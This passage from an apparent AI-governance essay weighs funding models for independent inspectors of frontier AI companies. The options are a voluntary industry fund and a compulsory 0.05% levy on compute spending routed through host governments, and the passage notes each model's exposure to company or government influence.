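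This separates the company from its assessor, much as the central pool did in Gujarat. But contributions would be voluntary, so a company could refuse to join or could leave after a bad report. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start the fund. If AI companies controlled the fund's board, they would together regain the power to choose lenient assessors.

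A host government could make the contribution compulsory and use it to pay an international bill. A 0.05% charge would raise about $363 million if it applied to all of the $725 billion that the four American companies planned to spend in 2026. The United States would owe about the same amount, $360 million, if members were charged by hosted compute. The inspectorate would receive the money from the government and choose its own inspectors, so no company could reward or punish the inspectors. The inspectorate would still depend on the American government to pass the money on.
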